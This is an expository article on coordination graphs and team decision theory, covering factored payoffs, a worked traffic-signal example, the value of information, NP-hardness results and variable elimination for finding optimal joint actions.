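# Coordination graphs: how many agents choose a joint action when payoffs are local and a context is observed first

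## The problem: many agents, local payoffs and an observed context

A coordination graph represents a joint decision by a team of agents whose payoff is a sum of parts, each depending on only a few of the agents. An agent is anything that chooses an action, such as a robot in a football team, a sensor that can point in several directions, or the controller of a traffic light. All the agents share the aim of maximizing the team's payoff, so they have no need to bargain. The problem is hard because the best action for one agent depends on what its neighbours do, their best actions depend on their own neighbours, and the number of combinations of actions grows exponentially with the size of the team.

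The name "coordination graph" comes from Guestrin, Koller and Parr's *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* (2001), which draws a node for each agent and an edge between any two that must coordinate directly. The mathematics is older and has roots in operations research and in the theory of teams, which economists began in the 1950s. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Tang and Jing, 2025) lists sensor networks, wind farms and mobile phone networks among the systems whose value splits into local payoffs, at least approximately.

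### The decision problem

Number the agents 1 to $n$. Agent $i$ chooses one action $a_i$ from a finite list, and the *joint action* $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ collects one choice from every agent. Before choosing, the agents observe a *context* $x$: the time of day, the weather, the queue at each light, whatever affects the payoff and lies outside their control. A function $u(x,a)$ gives the team's payoff. If every agent sees the whole context, the task is to find

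$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a u(x,a),$$

and a rule that assigns such a joint action to every context is an optimal *policy*.

Nothing in this is local yet. The further assumption is that the payoff is *factored*, meaning that it is a sum of smaller functions:

$$u(x,a) = \sum_{e} u_e(x_e, a_e).$$

Each term $u_e$ is a *local payoff*. Its *scope* is the set of agents whose actions it depends on, $a_e$ lists those agents' actions, and $x_e$ is the part of the context that matters to that term. *Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games* (Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan, 2011) gives this definition for payoffs without a context. We add the context as in *Graphical Models for Bandit Problems* (Amin, Kearns and Syed, 2011), where a payoff function takes both context variables and action variables as arguments. Once the agents observe $x$, each local payoff becomes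 a table with one number for each combination of actions by the agents in its scope.

The factored form takes far less space than a list of payoffs for every joint action. Suppose 100 agents stand in a row, each with four actions, and only next-door neighbours share a payoff. The full list would need $4^{100}$ numbers, about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$. The factored form needs 99 tables, one per neighbouring pair, with $4 \times 4 = 16$ entries each, or 1,584 numbers in total. Contexts add little if they are local too. If each table depends on its own yes-or-no sensor, the count doubles to 3,168, even though 99 sensors can show $2^{99}$ different contexts.

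A short description does not yet give the best joint action, because the tables overlap. Agent 7's action enters the table it shares with agent 6 and also the one it shares with agent 8, and the choice that is best in one table may be poor in the other. (Methods that find the maximum without listing every joint action do exist, and how well they work depends on the pattern of overlaps.)

### Three junctions

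A small case shows the overlap at work. Three junctions lie in a row along a main road. The controller at each gives green either to the main road (M) or to the side street (S), so there are eight joint actions. The context has two values, rush hour and quiet hours, and all three controllers know which one holds. The team's payoff is

$$u(x,a) = u_{12}(x, a_1, a_2) + u_{23}(a_2, a_3),$$

where only the first term depends on the context. In the table below, the first letter of each pair is the action of the lower-numbered junction.

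| Actions of the pair | Junctions 1 and 2, rush hour | Junctions 1 and 2, quiet hours | Junctions 2 and 3, always |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| MS | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SM | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| SS | 2 | 3 | 4 |

With eight joint actions it is still possible to write out every total.

| Joint action | Rush hour | Quiet hours |
|---|---|---|
| MMM | 5 + 3 = **8** | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| MMS | 5 + 0 = 5 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
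| MSM | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| MSS | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| SMM | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| SMS | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| SSM | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| SSS | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 + 4 = **7** |

The best choice is MMM in rush hour and SSS in quiet hours. Junction 3 must therefore switch from M to S when rush hour ends, even though the only table in which it appears is the same at both times. It must switch because the context changes what junctions 1 and 2 should do, and its own best action depends on junction 2's: M is better if junction 2 shows M (3 against 0), and S is better if junction 2 shows S (4 against 2). In a longer row, an agent may have to respond to a context that affects only a table many steps away.

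Two shortcuts fail here. One is to take the largest entry of each table. In rush hour these are MM for junctions 1 and 2 and SS for junctions 2 and 3, but junction 2 cannot show both M and S. The other is to change one light at a time and keep any change that raises the total. Suppose the lights are at MMM when rush hour ends, so that the total drops to 5. Changing junction 1 alone gives 4, junction 2 alone gives 3, and junction 3 alone gives 2. Changing two lights at once doesn't help either, since SSM and MSS also give 5 and SMS gives 1. The total rises to 7 only if all three change together. Ding and colleagues make the same point with three agents in a row who score 2 if they all choose action 0 and 1.2 if they all choose action 1. Once they have all chosen action 1, no agent gains by switching on its own.

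The numbers in the junction example are invented, but its form matches models in traffic research. *Real-Time Network-Level Traffic Signal Control* (2023) treats each intersection as an agent, puts an edge between neighbouring intersections, and adds individual costs and edge costs to get a total cost. The practical goal is a "green wave", in which successive signals turn green in time for the same group of cars. According to *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026), traditional max-pressure control does not explicitly coordinate signals across intersections. Each signal responds mainly to traffic just upstream and downstream of it, and neighbours influence one another only through the traffic they pass on.

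### Drawing the payoff

The coordination graph of the three junctions has a node for each junction and an edge between any two that share a local payoff. The graph is a line, with edges between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3, but none between 1 and 3. The missing edge means that for any given action at junction 2, the best action at junction 1 is the same whatever junction 3 does. Junctions 1 and 3 are still relevant to each other, as the switch at junction 3 shows.

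A *factor graph* represents the same payoff with two kinds of node, usually circles for agents and squares for local payoffs, and a line connects each square to every agent in its scope. For the junctions, the graph is a chain of three circles and two squares in the order junction 1, $u_{12}$, junction 2, $u_{23}$, junction 3. The context needs no node because the agents know it before they act and it only determines the numbers in the payoff tables.

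The factor graph adds nothing for the junctions, but it is useful when a local payoff involves three or more agents. A triangle of edges among agents 1, 2 and 3 could represent either three pairwise tables or one table over all three. A factor graph distinguishes the two, with three squares for the pairwise tables and one square for the single table. Alternatively, an edge can join more than two nodes, which makes it a *hyperedge* and the drawing a hypergraph. Oliehoek and colleagues use "coordination graph" for the pairwise case and "interaction hypergraph" otherwise. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) defines the coordination graph as a hypergraph, although the one it uses in practice contains only pairs.

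Some payoffs need scopes larger than pairs. Suppose the road authority values a full green wave and adds a bonus of 1 whenever all three junctions show M. No choice of pairwise tables can reproduce that bonus. To see this, add up the totals for the eight joint actions, with a plus sign where an even number of junctions show S and a minus sign where an odd number do. Each entry in a pairwise table enters this sum twice, once for each action of the third junction, with opposite signs, so the sum is zero for any payoff made of pairwise tables. For the rush-hour totals, it is 8 − 5 − 3 − 4 + 5 + 1 + 4 − 6 = 0. The bonus raises only the total for MMM, which makes the sum 1. Leaving out such a term can lead to a worse choice. With a bonus of 3 instead of 1, MMM would beat SSS in quiet hours too, by 8 to 7.

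*Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation* (Kok and Vlassis, 2006) describes a standard way to restore the pairwise form. For each larger local payoff, the method adds an artificial agent whose single action stands for a combination of actions by everyone in the scope. It also adds pairwise tables that force this choice to agree with what the real agents do. The artificial agent needs eight actions for the three junctions, and 1,024 for five agents with four actions each. The conversion therefore moves the action combinations of a large scope into the new agent's action list without reducing their number.

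The tables are not unique either. Adding 1 to the two rush-hour entries of $u_{12}$ in which junction 2 shows M, and subtracting 1 from the two entries of $u_{23}$ in which junction 2 shows M, leaves all eight rush-hour totals unchanged. Someone who observes only totals therefore cannot tell the two versions apart. This doesn't affect the decision, but it matters to anyone who wants to learn the local payoffs from data. The graph is also not unique, and the useful graphs are those with few edges. As Ding and colleagues note, adding edges to a valid coordination graph leaves it valid, since the extra tables can be all zeros.

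Sometimes no sparse graph fits exactly, and the sum only approximates the true payoff. The harm this does depends on the problem. In *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019) tried a game in which a team of six agents earns 6 if exactly one of them sends a telegram and nothing otherwise. They fitted sums of local payoffs over single agents, pairs and triples, and every version gave the wrong value for the joint action in which nobody sends. They think this is probably because each agent is usually idle when the team earns the reward, so the fitted sum gives too much credit when all the agents are idle.

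### Other graphs with agents or actions in them

Graphs in neighbouring fields can look identical to coordination graphs but mean something different. An edge in a coordination graph means that two agents share a payoff, whereas an edge in a communication network means that information passes between them. *Decentralized Contextual Bandits with Network Adaptivity* (Deng and Jia, 2025) studies a platform that sets prices in many cities and learns from the results. Each city is a node, and weighted links set how much one city's estimates count in another's. These links only make learning faster, because a city's revenue depends only on its own price and context. If the platform already knew how customers respond, it could set each city's price without regard to the others, so the coordination graph has no edges.

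The two kinds of graph can be related without being the same. *Distributed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Directed Coordination Graph* (2022) uses the coordination graph to derive a second graph of who must communicate with whom during learning. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Syed and Bai, 2025) gives the same agents separate graphs for physical influence, observation and reward. In its example of heating a building, zones that share a wall affect each other's temperature over time because heat crosses the wall, so the influence graph has edges. But if each controller measures only its own zone and aims only at the right temperature there, the observation and reward graphs have none.

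In a graph of similar actions, the nodes are actions rather than agents. Valko (2016), in *Bandits on Graphs and Structures*, considers a single learner who recommends films. Each film is a node, and edges join similar films. Neighbouring films tend to earn similar ratings, so a rating for one film is also evidence about its neighbours. For the junctions, such a graph could have eight nodes, one for each joint action, whereas the coordination graph has three.

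### Teams and graphical games

The closest related model is the graphical game, which Kearns, Littman and Singh introduced in *Graphical Models for Game Theory* in 2001. It also has a node for each participant and exploits the fact that only neighbours matter. But each player has its own payoff, which depends on its own action and those of its neighbours, and tries to maximise it. With two actions per player and $k$ players in a neighbourhood (the player included), a payoff table has $2^k$ entries instead of $2^n$. The goal is to compute a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies, possibly random, from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A team shares one payoff, so an agent has reason to care even about local payoffs that don't depend on its own action.

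The junctions play a game of this sort if each one receives the sum of the tables in which it appears. Junction 3 then receives only its entry in $u_{23}$. In rush hour it gets 4 under SSS and 3 under MMM, so it prefers the outcome that gives the team 2 points less. Both MMM and SSS are Nash equilibria, in rush hour and in quiet hours. This is because when one junction changes its action, its own payoff changes by exactly as much as the team's total, and no change by a single junction raises that total from either position. MMM in quiet hours therefore counts as a solution of the game, even though it gives the team 2 points less than its best joint action. The team's best joint action is always an equilibrium, as Oliehoek and colleagues observe, but an equilibrium is not always the team's best joint action.

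This conversion can also lose the compactness of the factored form. Suppose one agent is at the centre of a star with 99 neighbours, and every agent has four actions. The 99 pairwise tables hold 1,584 numbers in total, but after the conversion the central agent's individual payoff depends on all 100 actions, so a single table for it has $4^{100}$ entries.

### What the junction example takes for granted

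Three conditions make the example easy, and most research on coordination graphs deals with problems that lack them. First, the eight totals fit in a small table. With 100 agents there are too many totals to list, so the maximum must be computed directly from the local tables. Second, all three controllers know whether it is rush hour. If only junction 1 has the sensor, the others must choose actions without that knowledge, and the best policy may change. Third, the example supplies the local tables. An engineer seldom has them and must estimate the local payoffs from experience, sometimes from only the team's total payoff. In some recent work, the learner must find the graph as well.

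## Team decision theory: who sees what before acting (1955 to 1985)

The three controllers in the junction example all knew whether it was rush hour, but the economists who founded team theory started from organizations in which people share a goal and each knows something the others don't. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) chose the team as a first step towards a theory of organizations because it is such a simple kind of organization. Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different variables and may act on different information. Radner and Marschak (1955) circulated a long paper that Radner published in 1962 as *Team Decision Problems*, and in 1972 they published a book, *Economic Theory of Teams*.

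### Observations, rules and the value of information

Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, sets out the model in a form close to the notation used here. A context $x$ occurs with probability $p(x)$. Member $i$ sees only an observation $y_i = \eta_i(x)$, which may reveal all of the context, part of it or nothing. The list of functions $\eta = (\eta_1, \dots, \eta_n)$ is the *information structure*. A *decision rule* $\delta_i$ gives member $i$ an action for each observation it might receive. The team settles on all the rules in advance, and each member then applies its own without hearing from the others. The expected payoff is

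$$\Omega(\eta, \delta) = \sum_x p(x)\, u\big(x, \delta_1(\eta_1(x)), \dots, \delta_n(\eta_n(x))\big).$$

At the junctions, a controller with a sensor has $\eta_i(x) = x$. A controller without one receives the same observation at all hours, so its rule is a single fixed action. (Later work, including that of Oliehoek and colleagues, calls a private observation the agent's *type*.)

All team members share the same probabilities $p(x)$. Varaiya calls this assumption crucial, since the model does not allow them to have different expectations.

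The *value* of an information structure is the expected payoff under the best rules for it, $V(\eta) = \max_\delta \Omega(\eta, \delta)$. Extra information never lowers this value, because a member can always ignore it. Varaiya considers it badly posed, in general, to seek the structure that maximizes value minus the cost of sensors and messages. He would instead ask when one structure is at least as good as another for every payoff function. Statisticians had studied that question at length for a single decision-maker, but he expected most of their results to be difficult to extend to teams.

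### When no member can do better alone

A set of rules is *person-by-person optimal* if no member can raise the team's expected payoff by changing only its own rule. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which every player receives the team's payoff, so rules can be person-by-person optimal without being the best available, as MMM is in quiet hours. When all three junctions are informed, no junction can improve on either MMM or SSS by changing only its own action, in either period. This gives four person-by-person optimal policies, of which only MMM in rush hour and SSS in quiet hours is optimal. If the two periods are equally likely, that policy has an average payoff of 7.5, and the other three have 6.5, 6.5 and 5.5.

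Radner's main contribution in 1962 was to identify a large class of problems in which this cannot happen. A quadratic payoff with two members shows how:

$$u(x,a) = 2x_1a_1 + 2x_2a_2 - a_1^2 - a_2^2 + 2q\,a_1a_2.$$

Here actions are real numbers. The signal $x_i$ represents how good conditions are for member $i$'s activity, $a_i^2$ represents the cost of that activity, and $q$, between −1 and 1, represents how much the two activities help or hinder each other. The signals $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

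If neither member observes anything, the terms in $x$ average to zero and the best choice is $a_1 = a_2 = 0$, for an expected payoff of 0.

Now let each member see its own signal. Given $x_1$ and member 2's rule, member 1 sets the derivative of the expected payoff with respect to $a_1$ to zero, which gives

$$\delta_1(x_1) = x_1 + q\,E[\delta_2(x_2) \mid x_1].$$

Because the signals are independent, $x_1$ gives no information about $x_2$, so the last term is $q$ times member 2's average action. Write $m_1$ and $m_2$ for the two averages. The equation above and the corresponding one for member 2 then require $m_1 = q\,m_2$ and $m_2 = q\,m_1$, so both averages must be zero. Each member therefore sets its action equal to its own signal, $a_1 = x_1$ and $a_2 = x_2$. Each contributes $2 - 1 = 1$ on average and the interaction term averages to zero, for a total of 2. The members know about the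 interaction but can't exploit it, because neither can tell which way the other will move.

If both members see both signals, they solve $a_1 = x_1 + q\,a_2$ and $a_2 = x_2 + q\,a_1$ together, which gives $a_1 = (x_1 + q\,x_2)/(1-q^2)$ and $a_2 = (x_2 + q\,x_1)/(1-q^2)$. The expected payoff rises to $2/(1-q^2)$. If only one member shares a signal, the expected payoff is exactly halfway between the values with no sharing and full sharing.

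| What the members see | Expected payoff | With $q = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Each its own signal | 2 | 2 |
| Member 1 both signals, member 2 its own | $1 + 1/(1-q^2)$ | 2.33 |
| Both see both | $2/(1-q^2)$ | 2.67 |

Sharing both signals is thus worth $2q^2/(1-q^2)$, which is 0.67 when $q = 0.5$ and about 8.5 when $q = 0.9$. When $q = 0$, sharing is worth nothing because the payoff is a sum of one term for each member. The coordination graph then has two nodes and no edge. A zero interaction coefficient corresponds to a missing edge, and in this two-member team neither member then has any use for the other's signal.

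If the signals are jointly Gaussian with correlation $\rho$ instead of independent, member 1 expects $x_2$ to be $\rho x_1$, and the same equations give $a_i = x_i/(1-q\rho)$, which is still linear in the signal. Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, derive Radner's general result this way. For a quadratic payoff with a unique maximum and Gaussian signals, each member's best action is a linear function of what it sees plus a constant, and the coefficients come from a system of linear equations.

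### Why concavity is enough

All these solutions came from conditions on one member at a time, and those conditions give the team's true optimum because the payoff is concave. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) gives a modern version of the theorem that establishes this, which Krainak and colleagues had extended from Radner's. The paper states it for costs, and the version here is for payoffs. Suppose $u$ is concave and continuously differentiable in the joint action for every context, actions are real numbers or vectors, and the expected payoff is bounded above. Call a set of rules *stationary* if the expected derivative of the payoff with respect to each member's action is zero, given any observation that member might make. Then stationary rules with a finite expected payoff are optimal for the team, provided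 that certain expectations exist. If $u$ is strictly concave, they are also the only optimal rules.

The proof is short. Let $\delta^*$ be stationary and $\delta$ any other set of rules. A concave function lies below its tangent plane, so in every context

$$u(x,\delta(y)) \le u(x,\delta^*(y)) + \sum_i \frac{\partial u}{\partial a_i}\big(x,\delta^*(y)\big)\,\big(\delta_i(y_i) - \delta_i^*(y_i)\big).$$

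We average both sides over the contexts and, for member $i$'s term, group the contexts that give $i$ the same observation. Within a group, the last bracket is constant because it depends only on $y_i$, and the derivative averages to zero because $\delta^*$ is stationary. Every term of the sum is therefore zero, so $\delta$ does no better than $\delta^*$.

The payoff has to be concave in all the actions jointly. With $q = 2$ in the quadratic example, the payoff still curves downwards in each member's own action, so $a_i = x_i$ is still person-by-person optimal, with an expected payoff of 2. But if both members always choose 10, the expected payoff is 200, and larger numbers give an even higher one.

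The argument also fails when the payoff has kinks. Suppose two people lift a table and the payoff is the smaller of their two efforts, each between 0 and 1. That payoff is concave, but if neither makes any effort, neither can raise it by trying alone, although trying together would raise it. Radner's *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* (1959) uses an example to show how linear programming can find the best rules for payoffs made of linear pieces, without using derivatives.

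### Three junctions with partial sight

The payoffs from traffic-light settings have no derivatives either, and information affects them quite differently. Suppose rush hour and quiet hours are equally likely. If all three controllers see the context, they choose MMM in rush hour for 8 and SSS in quiet hours for 7, an average of 7.5. If none of them sees it, they must use one joint action for both periods. MMM earns 8 in rush hour and 5 in quiet hours, while SSS earns 6 and 7, so each averages 6.5. No other fixed joint action averages more than 5.

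If only one or two of the controllers have the sensor, the best average is still 6.5, whichever controllers they are. In rush hour every joint action other than MMM earns at most 6, and in quiet hours every joint action other than SSS earns at most 5. A policy that departs from MMM in rush hour therefore totals at most 6 + 7 = 13 over the two periods, and one that departs from SSS in quiet hours totals at most 8 + 5 = 13. Only the policy that plays MMM in rush hour and SSS in quiet hours reaches 15, and it requires every junction to switch, which a controller that cannot see the time of day cannot do. For example, if junctions 1 and 2 have the sensor and junction 3 stays on M, the total in quiet hours is 5 whether the informed pair both stay on M or both move to S.

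In the quadratic example with $q = 0.5$, each signal sent to the other member added the same 0.33. At the junctions, the first two sensors add nothing and the third adds one point. The value of telling junction 3 the time therefore depends entirely on which other junctions the road authority has told, even though the context never enters junction 3's own payoff table. If the authority added sensors one at a time and stopped when the next one brought no gain, it would install none. If each sensor cost 0.2, buying all three would leave 6.9, compared with 6.5 for buying none.

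### When one member's action changes what another sees

In the teams described so far, called *static* teams, no member's action affects what anyone observes. In a *dynamic* team, someone who acts early can change what a later member observes, so the early action also serves as a message. Witsenhausen showed in 1968 that Radner's result can fail in dynamic teams. Even with a quadratic payoff, Gaussian uncertainty and linear observations, the best rules may be nonlinear. Başar's *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample* places the example in a broad class of problems in which linear rules are optimal for some objectives but not for others.

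Ho and Chu found a condition under which linear rules are optimal again: whenever member $j$'s action affects what member $i$ sees, $i$ also knows everything $j$ knew. Since the team has agreed on its rules, $i$ can work out what $j$ did and subtract its effect from the observation, which leaves a static team. Ho and Chu call this information structure *partially nested*.

### Two members are enough to make the problem hard

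Varaiya thought that computing the best rules for a team took considerably more work than solving the same problem with one decision-maker. A designer would therefore choose a team only where physical or institutional constraints required separate decision-makers, and he suggested this as a reason the theory had so few applications. Seventeen years after Marschak's article, he could find only two applications that other authors regularly cited. One concerned airline reservations, and the other, McGuire's *Some Team Models of a Sales Organization* (1961), concerned a bakery whose truck drivers visit customers daily and try to supply each with the right amount of a single product.

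Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985) proved in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* that finding the best decision rules for a team of two is NP-hard. Each member has a finite list of possible observations and a finite list of actions. One table gives the probability of each pair of observations, and another gives the cost of each pair of actions after each pair of observations. The best rules are the two with the lowest expected cost. The problem is NP-hard even if each member has only two actions and every cost is 0 or 1. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP, and no known algorithm solves one in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input.

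Suppose two members each have 100 possible observations and two actions. Each member then has $2^{100}$ possible rules, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. Once one member's rule is fixed, the other's best reply is easy to compute, one observation at a time. Choosing the first rule is hard because the right action for any observation depends on what the partner will do after every observation that might accompany it. If both members saw both observations, there would be 10,000 contexts with four joint actions each, and a table of 40,000 entries would be enough to find the best joint action in every context.

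The proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans uses a problem with two sensors. Each sensor receives a measurement and sends one bit to a centre, which declares that a target is present only if both bits are 1. An observer who saw both measurements would always know whether the target was present. The proof treats each possible measurement as a true-or-false variable whose value is the bit the sensor sends on seeing it. Every pair of measurements that can occur together then imposes a condition on two variables, and the probability of an error is the total probability of the pairs whose conditions fail. Choosing the best bits thus resembles the standard NP-hard problem of satisfying as many two-variable conditions from a list as possible. To make the two problems match, they gave each sensor several copies of every variable and assigned high probabilities to the pairs of measurements that force the copies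 to agree.

Deciding whether the two sensors can avoid errors altogether is easy. *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1982) had shown that a fast algorithm can tell whether two agents with two choices each can always reach compatible decisions without communicating. Once one agent has three choices, the problem becomes NP-complete (NP-hard and in NP). Tsitsiklis and Athans added that it is also NP-complete for three agents with two choices each.

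These results imply that no method can quickly find the best rules for every possible pair of tables, unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. They also explain why person-by-person optimality is of limited help with discrete actions. Rules that pass the test are relatively easy to find, but Tsitsiklis and Athans knew of no simple way to tell whether such rules are the best ones. They stressed that continuous problems with several person-by-person optima have the same difficulty, so it is not caused by making the problem discrete.

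The theorem concerns the worst case, and Tsitsiklis and Athans conceded that average performance may matter more in practice. A computer can still solve small problems by trying every rule for one member and finding the partner's best reply to each. A member with ten observations and two actions has only 1,024 rules. If the sensors' errors are independent given the truth, each sensor needs to consider only threshold rules. With 100 possible measurements, each has 101 such rules, which leaves 10,201 pairs to compare. The calculation is also short when one member knows everything the other sees, because the better-informed member can adapt to its partner's action. Tsitsiklis and Athans recommended looking for approximate methods, though they left open whether fast ones with good guarantees exist for the sensor problem. They also suggested letting members exchange more messages than good decisions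 require, because the extra messages can greatly reduce computation.

A sparse coordination graph does not prevent this difficulty, since the hard cases have two members and a single edge. They are hard because the observations are private. When every member sees the whole context, the team can solve each context separately, and the remaining difficulty is the number of joint actions.

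## Variable elimination and the first coordination graphs (1972 to 2001)

When every agent sees the context, the payoffs are known, and the team only has to find the joint action with the largest total. Variable elimination finds it exactly, without listing every joint action. It removes the agents one at a time. Before removing an agent, it computes that agent's best reply to every combination of actions its neighbours might choose, and stores each reply with its payoff. Once no agents remain, the stored replies give the best joint action.

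Variable elimination grew out of dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s for decisions that form a sequence. Umberto Bertelè and Francesco Brioschi, of the Politecnico di Milano, worked on *nonserial* dynamic programming, for decisions whose costs overlap in any pattern. Their paper *Parametrization in nonserial dynamic programming* (1971) draws a graph with a node for each variable and an edge between any two variables that share a cost table. If the variables are the agents' actions, this "interaction graph" is what came to be called a coordination graph thirty years later. Their book *Nonserial Dynamic Programming* (1972) covers eliminating variables one by one, in blocks and at several levels.

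The same procedure appeared in other fields. Dechter's *Bucket elimination* (1996) opens with a version that tests whether a logical formula can be true, then presents several algorithms for probabilistic reasoning in the same form. The longer 1999 paper also covers Gaussian elimination for linear equations. In 2001 Guestrin and colleagues applied the procedure to agents that act together, and knew of no earlier work that had done so.

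### One agent at a time

The procedure has six steps.

1. Substitute the observed context into every local payoff. This leaves a list of tables that depend only on actions.
2. Choose an agent $i$ and take from the list every table with $i$ in its scope. The other agents in those tables are $i$'s current neighbours.
3. For each combination of the neighbours' actions, add up the matching entries for each action of $i$. Write the largest sum in a new table $e_i$, and store the action that achieves it as $i$'s best reply.
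4. Put $e_i$ on the list in place of the tables taken from it. The scope of $e_i$ is the set of neighbours.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no agent remains. The numbers left on the list add up to the largest possible payoff.
6. Go through the agents in the reverse order of removal and look up each one's best reply to the actions already chosen.

In the junction example, junction 3 appears only in $u_{23}$, which is the same in rush hour and quiet hours. Its best reply to M is M, which earns 3, and its best reply to S is S, which earns 4. So $e_3(\text{M}) = 3$ and $e_3(\text{S}) = 4$ in both periods.

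Junction 2 now appears in $u_{12}$ and $e_3$. Each cell below is the sum of an entry of $u_{12}$ and an entry of $e_3$, with the best reply in bold.

| Junction 1 shows | Rush hour, junction 2 on M | Rush hour, junction 2 on S | Quiet hours, junction 2 on M | Quiet hours, junction 2 on S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 5 + 3 = **8** | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 + 3 = **5** | 1 + 4 = **5** |
| S | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 + 4 = **6** | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 + 4 = **7** |

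In rush hour, then, $e_2(\text{M}) = 8$ and $e_2(\text{S}) = 6$. Junction 1 chooses M, junction 2's best reply to M is M, and junction 3's best reply to that is M. In quiet hours the two entries are 5 and 7, so junction 1 chooses S, and the replies give SSS. These are the same answers as the full list of eight totals gave. (The tie in quiet hours does no harm. Either reply would do, and junction 1 doesn't choose M anyway.)

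The method is exact because $u_{12}$ is a constant as far as junction 3 is concerned, so the maximization over $a_3$ can move past it:

$$\max_{a_1,a_2,a_3}\big[u_{12}(a_1,a_2) + u_{23}(a_2,a_3)\big] = \max_{a_1}\max_{a_2}\Big[u_{12}(a_1,a_2) + \max_{a_3} u_{23}(a_2,a_3)\Big].$$

With three junctions, elimination saves little work. In the row of 100 agents with four actions each, removing agents from one end takes 99 steps of 16 combinations each, plus a final choice among four actions. That is 1,588 combinations, compared with about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ joint actions.

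### Messages in place of sensors

The agents can run this procedure without a central computer. Guestrin's doctoral thesis, *Planning Under Uncertainty in Complex Structured Environments* (2003), which extends the 2001 paper, describes it as a protocol in which each agent does its own step and passes its new table on. An agent then needs to observe only the part of the context that affects the local payoffs it holds, and to communicate only with agents that share a table with it at some stage of the elimination.

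Passing messages lets the team earn more from a single sensor. If only junction 2 can tell the time of day, the best average payoff without communication is 6.5, and a second sensor adds nothing. With messages, junction 3 sends junction 2 the pair (3, 4). Junction 2 observes the time, adds the version of $u_{12}$ for that time and sends junction 1 either (8, 6) or (5, 7). Junction 1 chooses its action and tells junction 2, which looks up its own reply and tells junction 3. The team earns the full 7.5 with one sensor and four messages. Junction 3 never learns the time, since it only needs to know what junction 2 will do.

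If the agents cannot exchange messages but each sees the whole context, each can run the full elimination on its own and take its own action from the result. They must agree beforehand how to break ties. For example, if two agents with two actions each earn 1 only when their actions match, there are two best joint actions, and without a tie-breaking rule the agents could choose different ones and earn nothing.

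### The order of removal

Removing an agent can connect others that had no connection before. Guestrin and colleagues illustrate this with four agents in a ring, where agents 1 and 2, 2 and 4, 4 and 3, and 3 and 1 share tables. Agent 4's best reply depends on both agent 2 and agent 3, so its removal creates a table $e_4(a_2,a_3)$ and with it an edge between two agents who shared no payoff. The three remaining agents form a triangle. If each agent has two actions, listing all 16 totals takes 48 additions and 15 comparisons, while elimination takes 20 additions and 11 comparisons. (The journal article *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* by Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003) gives the same 63 operations for the full list but only 23 for elimination, which is fewer than a direct count.)

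The new edges make the order of removal important. Suppose a hub shares a table with each of ten leaves, and every agent has four actions. Removing the hub first means finding its best reply to every combination of the leaves' actions, so the new table has $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ entries. If the leaves are removed first, each has only the hub as a neighbour, so removing one means checking 16 combinations and produces a table with four entries. The hub then adds up its entries in the ten small tables for each of its four actions and chooses the action with the highest total.

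The *induced width* of an order is the largest number of neighbours any agent has left when it is removed. It is 10 if the hub goes first and 1 if the leaves go first. The induced width of a graph is the smallest induced width of any order, which graph theorists call the treewidth. With $n$ agents, $d$ actions each and an order of width $w$, each new table has at most $d^w$ entries, and the search checks at most $n\,d^{w+1}$ combinations. Trees, including rows and stars, have width 1, and a ring has width 2. If every agent shares a payoff with every other, the width is $n-1$ and elimination saves no work.

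Bertelè and Brioschi called this number the "dimension" of the problem and the choice of order the "secondary optimization problem", which was the subject of a paper they published in 1969. *An Application of Dynamic Programming*, Valtorta's 2002 lecture notes based on their book, gives an example with six variables and three tables, which cover variables 1, 2 and 3; 3, 4 and 5; and 4, 5 and 6. Eliminating variable 6 first leads to a width of 2. Eliminating variable 3 first leads to a width of 4, because it connects the four other variables in the two tables that contain it. With four actions per variable, the largest new table has 16 entries under the first order and 256 under the second.

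Finding the best order is hard. Arnborg, Corneil and Proskurowski showed in 1987 that deciding whether a graph has an order of at most a given width is NP-complete. In practice people use rules of thumb. The simplest is to remove an agent with the fewest remaining neighbours at each step, which Valtorta's notes recommend as often optimal or nearly so. With the hub, this rule correctly removes leaves first, since each leaf has one neighbour and the hub starts with ten. Guestrin and colleagues report that Bayesian network researchers, who face the same choice, have developed good rules for a wide range of practical problems.

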